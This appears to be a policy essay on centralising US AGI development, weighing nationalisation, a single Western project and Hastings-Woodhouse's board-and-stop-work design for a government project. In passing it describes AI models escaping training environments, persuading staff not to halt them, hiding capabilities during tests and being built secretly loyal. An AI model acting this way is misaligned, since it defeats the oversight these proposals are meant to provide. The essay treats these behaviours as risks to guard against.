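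Bostrom replies that the realistic alternatives are worse, and that an international body would take too long to set up. Forethought also seems to have lost some enthusiasm for the international option. Its *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) collects studies of a project shared between governments, but according to its introduction, the research group doesn't currently plan to pursue most of this work further.

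### Nationalisation without compensation

In late October 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for the opposite of Bostrom's guarantees, writing in the news outlet Zeteo that the government should nationalise the AI companies. When readers took this for a bailout, he republished the column on 2 November with a new introduction. Ackerman (2026) argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies from them.

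Ackerman argues that a few untrustworthy men control a technology that some of their own researchers think could kill everyone. He cites a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, under which he says regulators could block a model only if it risked more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. He describes this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is a hostile reading because a threshold for government intervention doesn't make smaller harms lawful. The threshold does show how much risk a company might ask the public to accept before officials could intervene.

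His legal route looks unworkable. Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. Congress could pass a new law, but the constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. At the companies' current values, compensation could cost more than the project.

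Ackerman's complaint about unaccountable owners would still apply under a better legal plan. But the government would also have to decide who would run the companies after taking them over. If it gave them to the Pentagon, the models would belong to the department that demanded Claude without its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### Would one project slow the race?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which describes itself as a rough research note, is the most direct attempt to compare one project with several. It concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralisation would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

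Supporters of a merger argue that an American company that delays a model for safety may lose to another American company, whereas a single project could use its lead over China to make such delays. Forethought agrees that a merger would reduce racing at home, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project would also compete, and the government could regulate separate companies to slow them down. Competing companies also have some reason to examine each other's models, and to make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

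The effect on the race with China is much harder to predict. Suppose that American companies lead by six months, and that pooling their compute extends the lead by a year, in line with Berg and Ho's estimate, to 18 months. If China pools its own compute in response and gains six months, and bureaucracy delays the American project by nine, the lead shrinks to three months, half the original lead. The figures for China's gain and the bureaucratic delay are invented, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate the real ones.

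A long lead also helps only if someone uses it to slow down. The Manhattan Project had no American rival, yet it continued after Allied intelligence found in 1944 that Germany was not close to building a bomb. A president who had asked Congress for hundreds of billions of dollars to beat China would find it hard to announce a pause, as Forethought also suspects. Sabotaging Chinese labs, as the Harrises propose, would make a Chinese crash programme more likely.

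### Would it stop theft?

Supporters argue more convincingly that a single project would be harder to spy on, because it would have fewer security systems to defend and could get the government's best protection. Forethought accepts that the project's model weights would probably be harder to steal, but expects China to try harder and sooner to steal them. If the project became large enough, it might also have more staff and buildings than the separate companies would have had, which would give spies more ways to get in. A spy as well placed as Klaus Fuchs was in the Manhattan Project could then learn the methods of all the merged labs.

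But the government could protect the companies without merging them. The Harrises want much stronger security at the existing labs even if no national project follows. Guarding several sites would cost more than guarding one, but companies with hundreds of billions of dollars to invest could pay for it if the law required them to.

Skilled people may be harder to find than money, because few counterintelligence officers know how to catch a foreign agent inside an AI lab. If the government had enough such officers for only one site, the case for a merger would be much stronger. Forethought's paper finds no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several sites, but acknowledges that it was not written by security experts.

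### Who would hold the power?

Aschenbrenner and Forethought both worry about concentrated power, but they worry about different actors holding it. Aschenbrenner fears that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government. He trusts courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders more than he trusts any company board, and points out that nobody gives private companies nuclear weapons as a check on the government's.

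Forethought fears that a small group in a single project working closely with the White House might build models secretly loyal to its own members, and few outsiders would have the skill to find out. The public would also have less access to advanced AI, because the project wouldn't have to sell its best models to keep up with competitors. Once the project's leaders were powerful enough, they might ignore any rules Congress wrote to prevent all this, though a rival company with a comparable model would be harder to ignore.

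The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives some support to both sides. Anthropic could refuse Hegseth's terms and take him to court because it was a separate company. Inside a merged project, its managers could have objected only to their superiors. But Hegseth could turn to OpenAI, so competition made it easier for him to punish a company that refused. Having several companies is therefore an unreliable check on the government, but a single project would remove that check.

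Concentrated power is the easiest of the three effects to predict, because it follows from the merger itself. The benefits depend on how Beijing reacts, whether leaders would use extra time to slow down, and how many sites the government can guard. That is a good reason to prefer several projects unless their security fails or regulation can't stop them from racing. People who think AI is very likely to escape human control may reasonably disagree. The Forethought paper puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent and says a higher estimate could change its conclusion.

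They also doubt that the market will force a merger. If AI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. For example, if they split $500 billion in revenue evenly and each spent $200 billion on development, each would make a $50 billion profit.

Forethought suggests two compromises. In the first, a central project could run only the safety tests and the initial, most expensive stage of training, then let private companies adapt and sell its models. This would preserve competition for customers, but the project would still hold the weights of the strongest models and need enormous amounts of compute. In the second, several companies could continue to build models but would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable one. That body would need legal authority to refuse and inspectors who could tell what a company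 was training, but not its own data centres. Neither the NSA's director nor Clayton's task force has that authority.

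## A published organisation chart for a government AGI project

In her 2025 paper, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving a civilian board of technical experts the legal authority to refuse a training run. She assumes that the US government has brought AGI development into one project under its direct control, perhaps by claiming the compute under the Defense Production Act. She suggests ways to make such a project less dangerous, many of them rules for stopping work, but doesn't argue for creating one. The weak point is the board's independence, because a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling would probably let a president dismiss its members whenever he disagreed with them.

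She based the design partly on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She doesn't say how many she interviewed, name them, or link particular proposals to what they told her, so the interviews are weak evidence that specialists agree with the design. People from that field may also have thought harder about AI risks than about how generals or budget officials would behave.

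### Six bodies and their lines of report

| Body | Work | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Technical teams | Build and test the models | Report to the board, named executive branch officials, internal audit and risk monitoring |
| Board | Approves large training runs and uses of models inside the project | Gets its authority from an act of Congress |
| Internal audit | Checks that staff follow the safety rules and that the rules work | Possibly under a special inspector general |
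| Risk monitoring | Estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage | Separate from the people who manage the risks |
| Geopolitics division | Tracks foreign AI projects and plans for crises | Possibly a Defense Department office, separate from the developers |
| Verification project | Develops ways to check that countries keep an AI agreement | In an Energy Department laboratory, outside the secret core |

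Hastings-Woodhouse drew her chart to show how information moves, so it doesn't specify who runs the project from day to day. By "project leadership" she means the board and officials whom the executive branch appoints. She describes no equivalent of General Groves. Somebody would still have to hire staff, allocate compute and set deadlines, and that person would probably become the board's main opponent.

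The technical teams would report regularly, perhaps quarterly, and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list. They would also report each time effective compute, computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grew by a set factor. When she wrote, OpenAI's own rules set that factor at two, Anthropic's at four and Google DeepMind's at six. A 64-fold increase would therefore trigger six reports under OpenAI's rules, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's. She wants abilities to become reportable well before they are dangerous enough to require a pause, to give leaders some warning.

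She copies the board's appointment process from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The AI board would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors on site. It would judge only whether a model was technically safe to train or use, and leave strategy to others. She admits that technical safety and strategy are not clearly separate.

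Agreeing on who counts as an expert would be difficult. She wants members who understand catastrophic AI risk specifically, and cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in that field. In the same survey, people who knew the concepts rated the risk differently from those who didn't. Any test of expertise would therefore affect how cautious the board was, and senators would probably fight over the test.

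Ordinary inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, lack the skills to audit AI research. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special one, like those Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the bank bailout of 2008. The risk monitors would estimate the probability of each bad outcome before the project moved to its next stage. A 1983 National Research Council report on chemical hazards recommended keeping risk assessment distinct from risk management, but not giving them separate staff. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes separate staff because she expects rivalry with China to bias the estimates.

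The geopolitics division, which she also calls the Intelligence and Scenario Planning Division, would prepare for five crises: an American pause, a threat of war, Chinese AGI, the theft of model weights, and a coup by people inside the project. She keeps it separate from the developers so that nobody can exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster.

The verification project would develop chips with built-in limits, perhaps under a contract with Nvidia, as well as remote sensing and inspections. Inspectors would need these because computations in a data centre leave no physical trace that would let them identify which ones broke the rules, whereas nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. Verification work is less sensitive than the models, so other countries could join in. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly worked together in 1988 to test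 ways to measure underground nuclear explosions.

### Four checkpoints for each model

The board would vote on the same model several times:

1. **Before pre-training**, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.
2. **After pre-training**, before the teams adjust the model's behaviour and improve particular skills.
3. **Before internal deployment**, when staff want to use the model for research or other work. The board could approve some uses and refuse others.
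4. **Before each expansion of permissions**, such as access to more data, computers or outside systems.

Each time, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't specify how large the supermajority would be. If it were four votes out of five, any two members could stop the project.

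These votes put the burden of proof on the developers. Nuclear regulation is similar in that a reactor's designers have to show that a large core meltdown is likely to happen less than once in 10,000 years. There is no comparable method of calculating risk for AI. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do, so passing the tests might not show that it is safe.

Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a watertight safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely. If the board followed her standard strictly, it might hold back the project's most important model for years. She thinks the government should prepare for that delay.

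The third checkpoint matters most once models can do AI research themselves. She estimates that if models made development 30 times faster, staff might need at least 30 times as many hours of review to keep up. She therefore wants both a hard limit on this speed-up and lists of decisions that no model may make.

### From an engineer's alarm to the board's vote

Suppose a junior engineer watching a training run sees the model trying to get out of its training environment. She has the authority to stop the run, but does so through a duty contact, a senior colleague who holds the post in rotation. The duty contact must not interact with the model while on duty, in case the model has become persuasive enough to talk people out of stopping it.

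The run stops, and within the hour the engineer sends a report justifying the halt to the audit and risk monitoring teams. If those teams find the threat credible, they escalate it within several more hours to the board and a senior official in the executive branch. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people. If nobody resolves the problem lower down, the board decides whether to resume, and the technical teams have to present a new safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse lists resuming after a pause among the decisions that might need a supermajority, in which case a minority of the board could keep the run stopped.

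The president could also order an immediate halt, for example because China had threatened to attack. A remote switch would be impossible because the data centre would have no connection to outside networks, so his order would go through the same duty contact. Because both kinds of emergency would depend on one person, the project would need a deputy for the post and a rule for what happens if the duty contact refuses.

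An engineer could also raise false alarms to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse considers allowing staff only to request a pause, with auditors or risk monitors quickly reviewing the request. She prefers the immediate halt because nobody knows how fast a model could escape control. Her preference seems right for short stops, since losing a few hours of training is much less serious than losing control of the model. But stopping one run doesn't stop earlier versions already at work elsewhere in the project. For those, staff would depend on the emergency plan in the model's safety case.

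### Alerts, dissent panels and stop-work rules

For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse borrows from CRITIC, a system for getting vital intelligence to the president. She dates it to 1959, but Tidwell's *Notes on the Critic System*, a declassified CIA article, puts its start in mid-1958. The NSA's *Did Anyone Tell the President* records that President Eisenhower accepted a ten-minute target in August 1958, when no communications system could meet it. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

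By 1979 any official could write an alert, and the NSA sent it to every recipient at once, ahead of other traffic. An AGI project would have to let contractors write alerts too. It would also need a wider definition of an emergency, because declassified rules held by the CIA restrict CRITIC to foreign situations or developments, which would exclude an American model that deceives its American testers. *DNI Issues Directive on "Critical Information"* (Aftergood, 2015) quotes a later definition that covers possible threats to national security more generally, so officials may already have some room to adapt the system.

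Less urgent disagreements would go to panels like those at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Hastings-Woodhouse likes that process because three people, ideally outside the dissenter's chain of command, examine the technical question, and a surrogate can speak for someone who wants to stay anonymous. But according to the commission's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023), the panel only makes recommendations, and an office director, a regional administrator or a deputy decides. Contractors can submit a dissent but can't appeal. If companies employed most of the AI project's researchers, the same rule would mean that the people most likely to notice a problem couldn't appeal.

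The commission used to aim for a decision within 135 business days, about six months, and sometimes took longer. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), it now aims for 11 to 21 business days. Staff rank each dispute by its importance for safety, and reviewers set aside their other work until they finish. The new timeline might be fast enough for an argument about next month's training run. But the panels consider only positions that the agency has already adopted, so the AI project would probably do better to copy a related procedure for objecting to a decision while it is still in draft.

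The engineer's power to stop a run has precedents in industry. Anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord if they suspect a fault, and many construction and manufacturing firms let workers refuse dangerous tasks. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a worker's right to refuse work that he reasonably feared could kill or seriously injure him. As Hastings-Woodhouse notes, this right doesn't let him halt everyone else's work. The AI project would have to write that wider power into its own rules and contracts. Toyota's workers also have an easier judgement to make than the engineer, who can't see a model's intentions the way they can see a badly fitted door.

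### A board the president could fire

Congress used to give commissioners some protection from the White House by limiting the grounds on which the president could dismiss them, including those at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and, later, the Atomic Energy Commission. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners because their service did not fit his priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

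The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The majority held that the constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be free to remove the people who use it for him. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners from being fired at will. The court did not strike down the agency itself, and in earlier cases it had struck out only the clause on removal. Congress could therefore still create an AI board with binding powers, but the president could probably fire its members at will.

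A lawyer for the board might seek an exception, but the argument for one looks weak. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the court did not fully define executive power. The court's examples, such as issuing regulations and suing companies, concern private parties, whereas the AI board would control a government project. But deciding whether the government may train its own most powerful model is, if anything, closer to the president's core duties than policing advertisements is.

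But in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the court upheld the protection of Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's distinct history, which it connected with the first national banks. An AI board would not have that history.

A board that only investigated and informed Congress would have a better chance of keeping its members' protection from removal. According to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*, the majority wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions but may not "foist" them on the president. Congress must therefore choose between a board that can stop the project and one whose members the president can't easily remove. The first would be more useful under a cautious president, and the second under a reckless one, provided that Congress acted on what the board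 reported.

The ruling may also affect people below the board. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling's language was "extraordinarily broad" and made no exception for civil service protections. The court has not decided whether those protections survive. If they don't, the president could dismiss the auditors, the risk monitors and a duty contact who worked for the government. He couldn't directly fire a contractor's engineers, but officials could withdraw their security clearances.

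The nuclear safety board that Hastings-Woodhouse takes as a model shows that a president can weaken a board without firing anyone. The board needs three members to act formally. It fell to two in January 2025, when its chair retired (DNFSB Office of the Inspector General, 2025). The acting chairman's term ended that October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member (Shetty, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, 2025). A 2019 change in the law had already stopped most members from staying on after their terms ended (GAO, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, 2025).

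The Spokesman-Review quotes the same auditors as warning that after a year without three members, the agency could offer "only nonbinding advice". Even at full strength, it could only make recommendations, which the Energy Department had to answer but could reject. The agency's staff kept working. In April 2026 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026), with Lee the only member named on its letterhead, wrote to the energy secretary about what it had observed during a government shutdown. The department had sent home most of the federal staff who supervise its weapons contractors, while the contractors continued nuclear work.

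Empty seats on an AI board would have the opposite effect if the law banned training without the board's approval, because the project would have to stop. Congress could use this to replace some of the protection the court took away. The Congressional Research Service suggests two tools that still look lawful: a minimum number of members for any decision and a supermajority for important ones.

The wording of the voting rule would matter. Suppose the law requires the votes of four-fifths of the members in office, and a new training run falls short with three votes to two. The president fires the two opponents, and the remaining three approve the run unanimously. If the law instead requires four votes however many seats are filled, firing the opponents gains him nothing until the Senate confirms a replacement. Congress would also have to forbid temporary appointments, and could bar the project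 from spending money on a run the board had not approved. Even then, a president whose party controlled the Senate could replace the opponents within weeks.

Other recent designs don't solve this problem. The project's leaders could presumably overrule the Harrises' ombudsman without involving the president. The House discussion draft of June 2026 would leave the government's testing centre under the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss. Under Bostrom's proposal to leave AGI in a company, the president couldn't remove the company's directors, but they would answer to shareholders who wanted a return.

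### Dissent inside a secret project

Hastings-Woodhouse wants staff to be able to report dangers without losing their jobs. A 2013 law, which Congress made permanent in 2016, protects contractors' employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An engineer who thought a model might escape control in a year could struggle to show that the danger was specific, especially if her colleagues disagreed. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

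It is also unclear whether existing law protects people who use an internal dissent channel. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblowers' complaints, has called the question "untested". The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wants Congress to cover such channels explicitly. An AGI project would need Congress to do the same for contractors.

Secrecy would add to these problems. The 2013 law has exceptions for intelligence work, so an engineer's protection could depend on whether the Energy Department or the NSA ran the project. Employees can take classified information to an inspector general or the intelligence committees, but may commit a crime if they tell a journalist. They would also depend on the same government for protection that decided what they could disclose. In 1945 Groves delayed Szilard's petition until it was too late to matter. A channel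 that ran straight to the board would prevent a project manager from delaying a complaint this way, as long as the board was willing to listen.

A secret project would also have trouble finding independent reviewers. The nuclear regulator can choose from a staff of nearly 3,000, most of whom had no part in the disputed decision. If the government had merged the leading labs, most of the people who understood the project's newest model would be working on that model. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests using the audit team, which would need enough technical staff of its own to disagree with the developers. Anonymity would be hard to preserve too, because if only four people could have seen a fault, a report about it would almost identify its author.

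People may not use the channel even without such secrecy. The nuclear regulator's staff use its formal processes at most about ten times a year. This may mean they settle most arguments informally, as the agency encourages, or that some are afraid to use them. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using dissent channels in government, and that retaliation sometimes happens despite the rules against it.

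### Would rivalry override a pause?

Hastings-Woodhouse expects a single project to escape the race between American companies. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed the company to weaken its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A government project could instead set one threshold for stopping and keep to it.

But China, the competitor that mattered most to the president, would still be there. Suppose the board has stopped a run, the safety teams need six months to understand what went wrong, and the geopolitics division thinks China is four months behind. The United States would then lose its lead during the pause. The board is supposed to judge only the model's safety, but its members would know this, and so would the president, who could replace them.

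Better intelligence might reduce the pressure. Hastings-Woodhouse recalls the panic in January 2025 over DeepSeek's R1 model, which sent American technology shares down sharply. Later analysis suggested that the model's performance was predictable from existing trends. A division with no stake in faster development might have told the president that. But if the Chinese project really were close, accurate intelligence would strengthen the case for resuming.

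For a long pause, she plans to tell China that the United States has stopped, show it evidence of the dangerous ability if possible, and begin negotiating a treaty. This could work if the evidence persuaded Chinese leaders that their own models would soon be just as dangerous. But they might suspect a trick, or see a chance to catch up. American officials would hesitate to share the evidence if it revealed how to build the model.

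Each government would then need a way to check that the other had stopped. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate that developers could build convincing prototypes of chips with enforceable limits after about 18 months of concerted work, while RAND expects such technology to take several years to develop and install. If the project had to pause in its first year, negotiators would have to rely on older methods such as inspections, satellite images and records of electricity use. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants work on verification to begin early. An Energy Department laboratory could start it before the government had decided whether to have an AGI project.
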